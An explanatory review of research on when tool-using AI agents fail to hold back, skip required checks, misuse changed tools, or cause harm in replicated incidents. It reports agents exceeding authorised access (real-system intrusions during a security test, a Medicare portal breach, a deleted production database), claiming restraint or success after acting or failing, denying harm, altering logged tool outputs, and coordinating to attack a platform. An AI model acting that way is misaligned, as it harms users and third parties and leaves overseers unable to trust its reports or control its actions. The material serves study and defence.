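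The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. The models correctly did 80.6% of the tasks they should do and declined 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini acted correctly more often than Opus (90.5% against 76.5%) but was worse at holding back (65.4% against 79.0%).

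The table averages the 17 models' paired scores for each reason to stop.

| Reason to stop | When it becomes visible | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No available tool can do the job | Before the first call | 67% |
| A critical tool fails | During the run | 56% |
| A new risk comes to light | During the run | 55% |
| The request leaves out a necessary detail | Before the first call | 51% |
| The request could mean several actions | Before the first call | 39% |
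| The stakes are too high to proceed without asking | Before the first call | 36% |
| The constraints conflict | Before the first call | 33% |
| Sources disagree | During the run | 28% |

Agents don't seem to do better when the reason to hold back is visible beforehand. The five reasons that are visible beforehand average 45%, and the other three average 46%. The kind of problem matters more. Agents notice a missing or broken tool much more reliably than a disagreement between two sources.

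General competence is also a poor guide to whether an agent will hold back. Within a model, success on tasks it should complete was almost unrelated to success on the paired versions where it should hold back, with an average correlation of −0.10. Agents were no more careful on tasks where a mistake would change the environment. They correctly held back in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information.

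A missing fact can cause real damage when an agent completes one step before flagging a problem with the next. In one task, a traveller asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Seven models cancelled the flight before flagging that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 115 runs (2.6% of those that called for restraint), an agent took the action and then claimed in its final message to have held back.

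Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model, so differences of a few points between models mean little. Language models wrote the environments and tasks, but three human annotators each rated at least 94% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed.

### A right result without the check

An agent that skips a required check still passes a test of the final state if the unchecked fact turns out to be favourable. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in simulated airline customer service. In one example, company policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says she booked that morning. The agent cancels without looking at the booking date. If she is telling the truth, the final state of the database is correct.

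The method uses ToolGuard, software that turns a written policy into code for checking each action that changes something. After a run ends, the method replays this code for every such action. When the code needs a fact, such as the booking date, a search program looks for it in the agent's earlier tool outputs. The program accepts the fact from any tool that could have supplied it, but not from the customer's statements. If the fact is missing and the final state is still correct, the run is a near-miss.

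The search program has to be reliable. The study used a version written by Claude Sonnet 4, which matched an author's labels perfectly on about 400 runs. Another version, written by GPT-5.1-Codex, also found all the near-misses, but more than half of the runs it flagged were false alarms.

Six models each made about 200 runs, and near-misses made up 8% to 17% of the runs that included a state-changing call. Those runs include failed ones, which by definition can't be near-misses, so weak agents look better than they are. Qwen2.5-72b had the lowest rate at 8.4% but failed 61% of its runs. About 16% of its successful runs were near-misses, the same share as for GPT-5-chat, which had the highest rate. The visible violations didn't help identify the agents with many hidden ones, though six models are too few to rule out a relationship.

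*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual actions in passing runs only. For a standard agent, 25.4% of state-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup. With a system that guides the agent through the whole workflow, the shares were 15.6% and 34.7%. SafeActBench counts such runs as failures, which is one reason its success rates are much lower than an agent's ordinary test scores might suggest.

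Near-misses matter for prediction because an agent that skips a check and is right by luck may fail later. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a clinic where a customer booking an appointment gives her number and says she is a Gold member, which entitles her to a discount. Nearly all agents work out the price without looking up her membership. In a test with honest customers the failure rate would be zero, but it would rise once people learned that they could get the discount just by claiming to be members.

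This seems to conflict with SafeActBench, where a requester's claim made agents more cautious, but the record was unavailable in that study. At the clinic, agents could find the record with one lookup, and the claim seemed to make that lookup unnecessary. A claim might make agents less likely to check, yet more cautious when a check finds nothing. Neither study tested both situations on the same tasks.

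### Which gaps can a deployer find in advance?

If a policy depends on a fact that no connected tool returns, every run that needs the fact will have the same gap. In the airline benchmark, for example, the policy lets agents book only flights with the status "available", but Rabinovich and colleagues had to add a tool for looking up the status. A deployer can find such gaps before any customer writes in by listing the facts that each state-changing action requires and the tool that supplies each one. Software can help with the list. ToolGuard works from policy documents, and AgentPex extracts rules from an agent's prompts. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex as a tool for checking finished runs.

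Other gaps are in the request itself, such as a missing order number or an instruction that could refer to two charges. In 166 of the 263 pairs in AgentAbstain, the reason to stop was visible in the request or the list of tools. A deployer can't know these requests in advance, but a separate check could catch many of them before the agent makes its first tool call.

A deployer usually can't tell before a run whether a particular customer's record exists or agrees with another record, but can estimate how often records are missing or conflict. Suppose a shop searches its database and finds that 4% of the charges customers dispute have no record of refund eligibility. If its agent behaved like those in the withholding experiment, about 2% of requests would end in an unsupported refund. During a run, the harness could look for the record as soon as the agent named the charge. A later warning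 is often possible too, because in 74% of the failures that Liu and colleagues found on tasks with a runtime trigger, a tool result had already shown the agent the reason to stop.

Skipped lookups are harder to predict because the fact is available in the environment and missing only from the trajectory. They still cluster, though. In the airline tests, agents most often failed to check the flight's status, typically when changing a reservation to a new flight. A guard on that action can inspect the earlier calls and block the change until the agent has checked the status.

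## Do unfamiliar configurations predict failure?

An agent can have every record it needs and still fail because it is wrong about its tools or surroundings. The word "unfamiliar", which people often use for such set-ups, covers three different situations that a deployer would each measure differently.

| Meaning | Example | What a deployer can measure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is unlike those in the model's training | A refund tool from a small vendor that uses its own codes | How well the model uses the tool, with and without its documentation |
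| A known tool has changed | The refund tool now takes pence instead of pounds | Differences between the versions' definitions, and between their results for the same call |
| The environment isn't what the agent has been told | A "test" account holds real customers' money | Whether each statement in the prompt is true |

In HEART, a method for estimating human error, unfamiliarity can multiply a person's probability of error by up to 17. An unfamiliar configuration can have almost no effect on an agent or make failure nearly certain, depending on whether the agent can see the unfamiliar detail and whether it already assumes something different.

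### Tools unlike those in training

In theory, a tool's distance from the training data limits how badly a model can do with it. *Tools as Continuous Flow for Evolving Agentic Reasoning* (2026) treats tools as points in a space where similar tools lie close together, and derives the bound

expected error on new tools ≤ expected error on their nearest training tools + *C* × (*δ* + *ε*)

where *δ* is the distance from the new tools to the region that the training tools occupy, *ε* is the furthest that any point in that region lies from an actual training tool, and *C* is a constant.

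A deployer can't calculate this distance for a closed model, because developers rarely publish the training data or the list of tools the model was trained on. A tool's release date is only a rough guide, since a new tool may have the same interface as an old one. Even a known distance could mislead, because the bound depends on similar tools having similar error rates. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Experience Rot* that in the to-do list service Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others. Two such tools could have almost identical descriptions, yet a call that correctly sets the highest priority in one would set the lowest in the other.

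The model's behaviour is easier to measure. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) replaced tool names with codes such as "Tool_a2fb" and tested models at several stages of training. A deployer can run the same test on a closed model, and a large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relies on recognising tool names. The deployer can also leave out part of the documentation to see what the model assumes. When Xu and colleagues didn't explain how a calendar tool numbered its months, agents succeeded in every run where January was month 1 and in 40% of runs where it was month 0.

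*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in commercial data services. One service has a language field that accepts codes such as "en", though its documentation lists none of them. Every model used the right codes anyway, because they belong to a public standard. Another service accepts at least 18 names for company departments, but its documentation gives only one, as an example. Twelve models tried to fill in that field a total of 88 times, and every time they used a name that the service didn't accept. The service returned an empty result with no error message. The failures stopped when the researchers listed the accepted names in the tool's definition, with none in 89 attempts.

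A model with very narrow training may ignore a new tool even when given its description. *WeaveAgent* (2026) describes a satellite-image analysis agent that was trained with two tools and then tested on 62 queries that needed a third. None of the agent's three trained versions chose the new tool for any of these queries. One version called a familiar tool for 51 of them and no tool for the other 11.

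Broader training seems to help agents with unfamiliar tools. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) reports that ToolLLM did well on a benchmark whose tools were all absent from its training. *Toolcompass* (2026) suggests one reason such transfer is still limited. After a common form of reinforcement learning, a model's internal representations grouped tool calls mainly by application and much less by function. Practice with one company's calendar app may therefore help little with another company's.

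### False documentation and incomplete requests

In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the information around a tool gets worse. For each of four models, they collected 600 runs and used the original tool calls as the correct answers. They then applied 15 kinds of change, one at a time, to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the tool's results. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent sent a tool a value that departed from the task, such as the wrong region or date.

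| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Documentation** | | | | |
| Descriptions of required fields removed | 19.0 | 15.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Usage examples removed | 20.5 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 17.8 |
| Descriptions taken from unrelated tools | 27.8 | 26.0 | 18.7 | 11.7 |
| Two descriptions swapped | 21.5 | 19.0 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Descriptions reordered | 20.7 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
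| Wrong data types | 46.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 14.2 |
| **User's request** | | | | |
| First detail removed | 58.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| Last detail removed | 58.8 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 44.3 |
| Details put in complicated phrases | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Similar but irrelevant details added | 20.7 | 19.5 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| **Tool's results** | | | | |
| Field names replaced with "Object" and a number | 18.3 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
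| Prefix added to identifiers | 20.3 | 18.3 | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Field names in camel case (likeThis) | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Field names with underscores (like_this) | 18.8 | 19.3 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Corrupted format | 19.2 | 13.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |

Many of the errors in the first two columns probably have nothing to do with the changes. Putting field names in camel case is cosmetic, yet GPT-3.5-Turbo departed from its original answers in 19% of runs, and it would probably have done so about as often if nothing had changed. Wrong data types raised the departure rate above the camel-case rate by 27 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 29 for GPT-4o-mini, 37 for ToolLLaMA-v2 and 7 for Qwen2.5-Plus.

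By the same comparison, removing the descriptions of required fields added no failures for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it led agents to leave out more values. ToolLLaMA-v2 omitted information in 22% of those runs, compared with 1% of the camel-case runs. Most of these models did worse with a false statement about a field's type than with no description.

Removing a detail from the request had the largest effect, because the models tended to make up a replacement. They avoided this when the rest of the request implied the missing value, or when another tool could supply it. The rate of invented field names hardly depended on the changes, staying below 4% of runs under every condition, and Xiong and colleagues attribute these errors to the models themselves. All four models are old, so the ranking of the changes by effect is probably a better guide to current agents than the percentages.

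### Longer tool lists

Even a familiar tool can be hard to pick out of a long list. In *HumanMCP* (2026), three small models became 9 to 10 percentage points less accurate at finding the right tool when the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.4% to 88.2%.

*ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) made 384 matched comparisons across 12 configurations and found no clear drop in success rate from extra tools when agents had to complete whole tasks. Adding ten irrelevant tools changed the success rate by −0.5 points (95% interval −1.8 to 0.8), and offering every available tool changed it by −2.9 points (−7.0 to 0.5). However, the full list added about 17,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to each run.

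The number of tools may matter less than how closely they resemble each other. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that similar but wrong tools made errors more likely, especially in long tasks, though the number of reasoning steps mattered more. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) describes a similar problem in scientific work, where an agent may have to choose between two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions. Expanding the tool library from 100 tools to 500 didn't reliably improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it.

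*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) reports that adding one tool with an overlapping description lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 4.7 points on 300 tasks. Each original task offered only one tool, so the model could not choose the wrong one until the second was added. The result may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding one tool to a set of 50.

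### When a known tool changes

Tools change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced the history of 515 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

A change the agent can see may do very little harm. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also renamed fields without changing their meaning, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. Adding outdated examples to the descriptions lowered it by 1.3 points. The score on the unchanged tasks varied by one point between repetitions, so neither drop is clearly distinguishable from noise.

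Liu and colleagues found much larger effects when they had a language model rewrite 123 servers over five rounds. They tested 12 models on 201 tasks, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Some weaker models' scores didn't fall at all. The largest drops, of 0.8 to 1.0 points, came with new tools and rewritten descriptions, while removals came with almost no drop. However, the language model that rewrote the servers chose which changes to make, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each kind of change.

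In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tool it searched by city and found them all. The new description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes, so the agent looked them up and searched for trains between just two stations.

The scores may have dropped because the tasks suited the rewritten servers less well. Liu and colleagues had created the tasks for the original servers and kept only those that seemed solvable there. A test with real older versions is consistent with this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the older ones, which didn't match the tasks. The drops don't show that agents keep relying on an old version, because each run started afresh, with no record of earlier runs.

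Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of experience by giving agents the same final task with different histories. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent writes "attendees" again, although the tool's current definition lists "guests". The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants. The agent then tells the user that everything is arranged.

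The table gives success rates on the final task for six models. Incomplete documentation gave the range of a value, such as 1 to 4, without explaining what the numbers meant.

| Documentation | No experience | Experience with the current version | Experience with the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |

Agents that had used the old version did worse than agents that had never used the tool. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task on the old version to 33% after three and 26% after ten. A measure of unfamiliarity would therefore have ranked the risks backwards. Experienced agents looked up the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their knowledge was still valid. When the documentation was complete, they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs.

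Telling agents that the service had changed and giving them a version number raised success only from 46% to 50%. Telling them to check the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction was next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when the instruction was in the system prompt. With incomplete documentation, agents succeeded only 25% of the time when the instruction was next to the request, and 69% of the time when they were asked to reread the stored result and correct it. This second approach achieved 91% with complete documentation, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

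In this experiment, agents that kept their experience in notes or saved scripts lost 20 to 30 percentage points after a change, compared with 53 for agents that had it in the conversation. The services were small and artificial, and each differed in a single silent change. Still, a deployer can check for the same risk by comparing the dates of an agent's saved notes with the tool's change log.

A change log or a comparison of tool definitions won't reveal every change. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examined real releases. One version of the database tool DBHub can change data in its supposedly read-only mode, while a later version with the same definition rejects the same call. To find such a difference, a deployer has to run identical test calls on both versions and compare what they do. Comparing definitions could catch a change in GitHub's MCP server, whose definitions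 differ between versions. If an agent asks the server to create a code repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private.

The definition can at least indicate whether a wrong value will cause a visible error. Li and colleagues sent altered values to services from 27 vendors. All 111 invalid values for fields with machine-readable rules produced an error. When the rules were only in prose, 44 of 61 invalid values produced no error. Of the 111 errors for machine-readable rules, 110 came from a checking layer in front of the vendors, run by a company the researchers are affiliated with. A deployer without such a layer might see fewer errors. An undeclared field is riskier still, because four of the five services the researchers tried ignored one.

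### A simulation with a live connection

Sometimes an agent's tools work as expected, but it has been told something false about its surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a fictional network.

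The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the environment. Neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. The three models encountered different signs that something was wrong and responded differently.

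| Model | Signs that the systems were real | How the model read them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It had trouble reaching the fictional company, but a real one with the same name was online | It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real. In two runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for this reason. |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | It had to open accounts with outside services, and its connections used genuine security certificates | It noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, then decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered |
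| An internal research model (one run) | A system it had entered belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise | It treated the systems as simulated for most of the run, then concluded that this one was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for believing it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the certificates, and the date on the systems was in 2026. Both details were genuine, but they may have looked strange to a model trained mostly on data from earlier years. Its unfamiliarity with these details thus supported the false statement in its prompt.

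Anthropic notes that security tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target wasn't clear evidence that the prompt was wrong. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That explanation fits Mythos 5 better than Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real system and carried on. Anthropic also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the newest model's better behaviour, because the three models faced different scenarios.

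### Would a configuration check have flagged the risk?

Someone could have found the mismatch by trying to open an outside web page from each machine that Claude could use. The prompt implied that this would fail, so if a page had loaded, it would have shown that the prompt was false. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have worked, because both companies believed the machines were isolated. Looking up the fictional company's name online would also have revealed the clash behind the four Opus 4.7 runs, which did the most serious harm.

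Anthropic says that measures such as carefully testing every route to the internet could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

Such a check can identify a dangerous set-up, but not which runs will do harm. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs combined the false statement with an open connection, so the failure rate for a false prompt can't be calculated from these figures. Four of the six harmful runs came from the same scenario. Most of the runs that a check flagged would probably have been harmless, but this matters little when closing one connection protects them all.

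It is less clear how much the false statement contributed. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope, but it hasn't reported a controlled test. One could test this by running the same exercise on an isolated simulation of the internet, with a truthful prompt in half the runs and the false prompt in the rest.

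## Do hazards left in the environment by design predict harm?

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business for software founders. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The project was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it said the deletion was permanent. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and Replit recovered the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

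Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, trace the deletion, which involved no attack on the agent, to the conditions the agent was working in. It had credentials for the production database, which served the live site, and a task that seemed to need a database change. Its development work used the same database. Sharing the database did no harm until an agent ran a destructive command, so it was a latent condition in Reason's sense.

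To test this account, the researchers rebuilt the incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search in a demo application, and a README file includes a note that the tests use the production database. The tests recreate a table of executives every time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. Agents built on five current models erased the records in about half of the runs. In 15 runs where the tests used a temporary database, the agents erased no live records.

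### With the hazard and without it

The system behind this experiment, ROGUE-AI, treats an incident report as a claim that a certain hazard makes a certain harm more likely. For a given model, the size of the effect is

effect = Pr[harm | do(hazard)] − Pr[harm | do(no hazard)]

where "do" means that the experimenter adds or removes the hazard instead of finding it in a log. Across all the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 runs without it. The effect for this model is therefore 17.9% minus 0.2%, or 17.7 percentage points.

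The control keeps whatever makes the harmful action attractive. In the Replit control, the agent can still run the tests, because a control without tests would differ from the incident in two ways. Wang and colleagues set five conditions for a valid replication.

| Condition | How they check it | In the Replit replication |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can reach the hazard | A script that acts recklessly must cause the harm | The script wipes the live records |
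| The harm needs the hazard | The same script must do no harm in the control | The live records survive |
| Only the hazard differs | Code compares files, tools and prompts | Only the database used by the tests changes |
| Ordinary work leads to the hazard | A model from another vendor works through the task | Running the tests is a normal way to check a repair |
| The build matches the report | Each element must come from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for gaps | The builder may not add rules, pressure or hints |

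If a build meets the first three conditions, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in that build. The other two conditions determine whether the estimate applies to the original incident. In seven replications that reproduced the harm, no control passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, so something other than the hazard may explain part of the difference in harm rates.

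After each run, code checks the database, files, sent mail and payments for harm. The agent's own report isn't used because it is often wrong. In their final messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. Logs can also be unreliable. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of another incident, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

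### How often the harm recurred

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents and built 108 replications of 96 of them. The five models they tested caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The table shows the percentage of runs with the hazard that ended in harm, by cause, and omits three causes with four or fewer replications each.

| Cause (replications) | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
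|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or altered tool (13) | 49 | 73 | 62 | 62 | 67 |
| No check on a high-impact action (19) | 32 | 43 | 29 | 44 | 43 |
| Agent leaves its scope to reach a goal (9) | 21 | 28 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Wrong target, such as the live database (10) | 21 | 17 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Planted instruction in a page, email or file (43) | 7 | 9 | 0 | 22 | 28 |
| Agent breaks an explicit rule (8) | 0 | 0 | 23 | 23 | 30 |
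| **All replications (108)** | **18** | **25** | **19** | **31** | **33** |
| All without an attacker (48) | 20 | 24 | 26 | 31 | 29 |
| All with an attacker (60) | 16 | 26 | 13 | 32 | 37 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that, for all five models, incidents without an attacker caused more harm than planted instructions. For DeepSeek, the difference is one percentage point (29% against 28%). If the comparison also includes malicious tools and other attacks, three of the five models did slightly more harm when there was an attacker. The results show that ordinary hazards deserve as much attention as attacks, but not that they are generally more dangerous.

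The catalogue of incidents is stronger evidence for testing ordinary hazards. Of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test or demonstration, 62 involved no attacker and only two involved planted instructions. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and an unchecked high-impact action (21). By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products involved an adversary. These counts aren't failure rates but, like those in the incident registry, they suggest that tests built only from attacks miss hazards that cause harm without an attacker.

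The harm rate may fall with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 replications, compared with 15% to 35% for the five main models on the same replications. How it would have done on the rest is hard to say, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 of them and a set-up error removed another 15.

### Does the hazard matter more than the model?

All five models caused harm in 18 replications, only some did in 39, and none did in 51. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, while differences between models explained 2%. Some of that 75% reflects chance. If the analysis used one rate for each model in each replication, it had 540 rates, and grouping 540 random rates into 108 replications would explain about 20% of their variance.

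But the cause of the incident explained only 18% of the variance. An auditor therefore learns much less from being told that an environment has "a wrong-target hazard" than from watching an agent work there.

In the repeat tests, a few trial runs were enough to predict most later outcomes. Wang and colleagues ran 15 well-known replications three to six times each with GPT-5.6-luna, and later ran each one another 30 to 60 times. The harm rate in the later runs was 0% in five replications, at least 90% in seven, and between 40% and 70% in the other three. Harm occurred in almost exactly half of the 510 later runs. Predicting that each replication would repeat the more common outcome from its original runs would have been right in 472 of the 510 (93%).

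That is very accurate for predictions of single runs, but it depends on repeating the same request in the same environment, which seldom happens in real work. The average also hides large differences between models. GPT-5.6-luna never erased the records in 66 runs of the Replit replication, so all the harm there came from other models.

A written description of a hazard predicts harm less reliably than a trial run. In another test, a different builder recreated 11 incidents from their catalogue records without seeing the original replications. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 runs in the new versions and 11 of 33 in the originals. These rates are similar, but the two versions gave the same result on whether the harm recurred for only six of the 11 incidents. With three runs per version, chance could explain much of this mismatch, but small details of the build probably matter too.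 The records were enough to predict the overall rate here, but not in which environments the model would cause harm.

### Warning the agent about the hazard

If agents cause harm because they don't recognise a hazard, telling them about it should help. Wang and colleagues tested this by running each model on 7 to 11 replications where it had caused harm in at least two of three earlier runs. They added a note after every tool output, or changed the task or environment.

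| Change | Harm rate across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| Neutral note that doesn't mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2.5–62% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| Environment contains a safe way to do the task | 67–100% |
| Task names the safe way | 17–60% |

In the Replit case, the consequence given in the note is that the tests drop the production database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 runs (2.5%) when the note included the consequence, compared with 58% of runs when it didn't. The neutral note was as long as the full warning, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement. The result also fits the earlier finding that general instructions to be careful do little, since these notes were specific.

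A deployer can write such a note only after finding the hazard. A deployer who knows that the tests drop the production database could also point the tests at a different database, which would protect the data from every model. Notes are more useful when the deployer can't remove the hazard, for example because a customer owns the system.

The researchers also rewound 208 harmful runs to just before the harmful step and had each model choose again, five times from the original context and five times after each of several edits. In 63 runs, harm fell by at least half when they removed the task's request for the step or the pressure to take it. In 53, a warning at either of two points had the same effect, which suggests that the agent had never seen the hazard. Some runs are in both groups. In another 42 runs, no edit halved the harm, not even a warning in the last tool output before the step.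 DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for 37 of these.

Once an agent had reached the point of causing harm, it would usually do so again from the same context. Only 14 of the 208 cases were slips that the model mostly didn't repeat.

The agents gave little warning of the harm in their own words. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them (39%), the agent had read a tool output that showed the hazard but never named the hazard before acting. A monitor that looked for an agent voicing concern would have missed all 64 runs, while one that read the tool outputs could have caught some or all of them.

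Rules may be even less effective when the environment offers a way around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unassigned message board during a security evaluation, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To study this kind of coordination, Wang and colleagues gave tasks to 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish. When a line in a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it. The agents could read each other's posts, so this is weaker evidence than 11 independent decisions would be. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running. In a different set-up, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite a rule against messaging other workers, though a sentence about scoring may have added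 pressure.

### Stopping the harmful action

A defence outside the model can work even if the agent never notices the hazard. The table pools the five models' results for defences taken from the incident reports or from vendors' fixes. In some tests, the researchers also changed the form of the harmful action to see whether it would get past the defence.

| Defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm after changing the action's form |
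|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| A simulated user must confirm | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

The rows use different replications, so ranking them wouldn't be fair. Some of those replications may also have caused little harm even without a defence. A closer comparison involved a tool whose description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a digital fingerprint of the description.

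The perfect score for confirmation partly reflects an ideal user who approved only actions requested in the task. Real users may approve actions out of habit or turn the prompts off. Confirmation can also hinder the agent's work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation and 94 of 234 without a defence, though the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation.

### Why the 89% is not a forecast

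ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications, but this figure does not measure predictive accuracy. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications (53%). Only 32 replications passed the researchers' statistical test.

For the 51 replications that no main model had reproduced, other agents read the transcripts to find out why. Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of them unchanged, including a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Another 16 worked in later rounds, for example after a builder gave the agent more turns or restored a missing product detail. That brings the total reproduced to 96 of 108.

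Changing the environment or the model until the predicted harm occurs is a reasonable way to test whether a reported mechanism can cause harm. The controls received the same changes, so a modified build could still show that the hazard caused the harm. In each of five modified replications, GPT-4.1-mini caused harm in 5 to 10 of the 10 runs with the hazard, and it caused none in 100 control runs. But a forecaster can't keep making changes until the harm occurs.

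Hindsight had also shaped the sample before any agent ran, because every hazard came from a public report of a failure or a successful attack. The catalogue doesn't include, for example, a shared database that an agent has used for two years without trouble. Dekker's objection to accident investigators therefore applies too. The matched control can show that the blamed feature matters, but not that anyone would have picked it out beforehand.

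The harm rates of 18% to 33% also don't indicate how often a hazard causes harm in normal use, because the builders made sure an ordinary run would reach the hazard. Suppose one task in 500 at a real company leads an agent to the shared database, and the agent then causes harm a quarter of the time. One run in 2,000 would end in a deletion. A team with 200 runs a day could expect a deletion about every ten days, but nearly all of the runs an auditor had flagged would be harmless.

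One of the study's checks comes closer to a forecast. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was told to follow every instruction it received and worked through each replication two or three times. It failed the check in 44 of the 51 replications that the main models didn't reproduce, and in 6 of the 55 that they did reproduce and that had controls. Used to rank environments by danger, the check has an AUC of about 0.88. That figure is probably too high for general use, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also one of the five models whose results it was predicting. The check also needs code that already specifies what counts as harm.

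### A replication with the wrong cause

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent was looking for public data on spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found another way in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

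In Wang and colleagues' version, the browser has a saved sign-in that opens a restricted part of the portal. The five models used it in 14 of 15 runs, and none entered the restricted area in 30 control runs. This difference is one of the statistically clearest results in the study.

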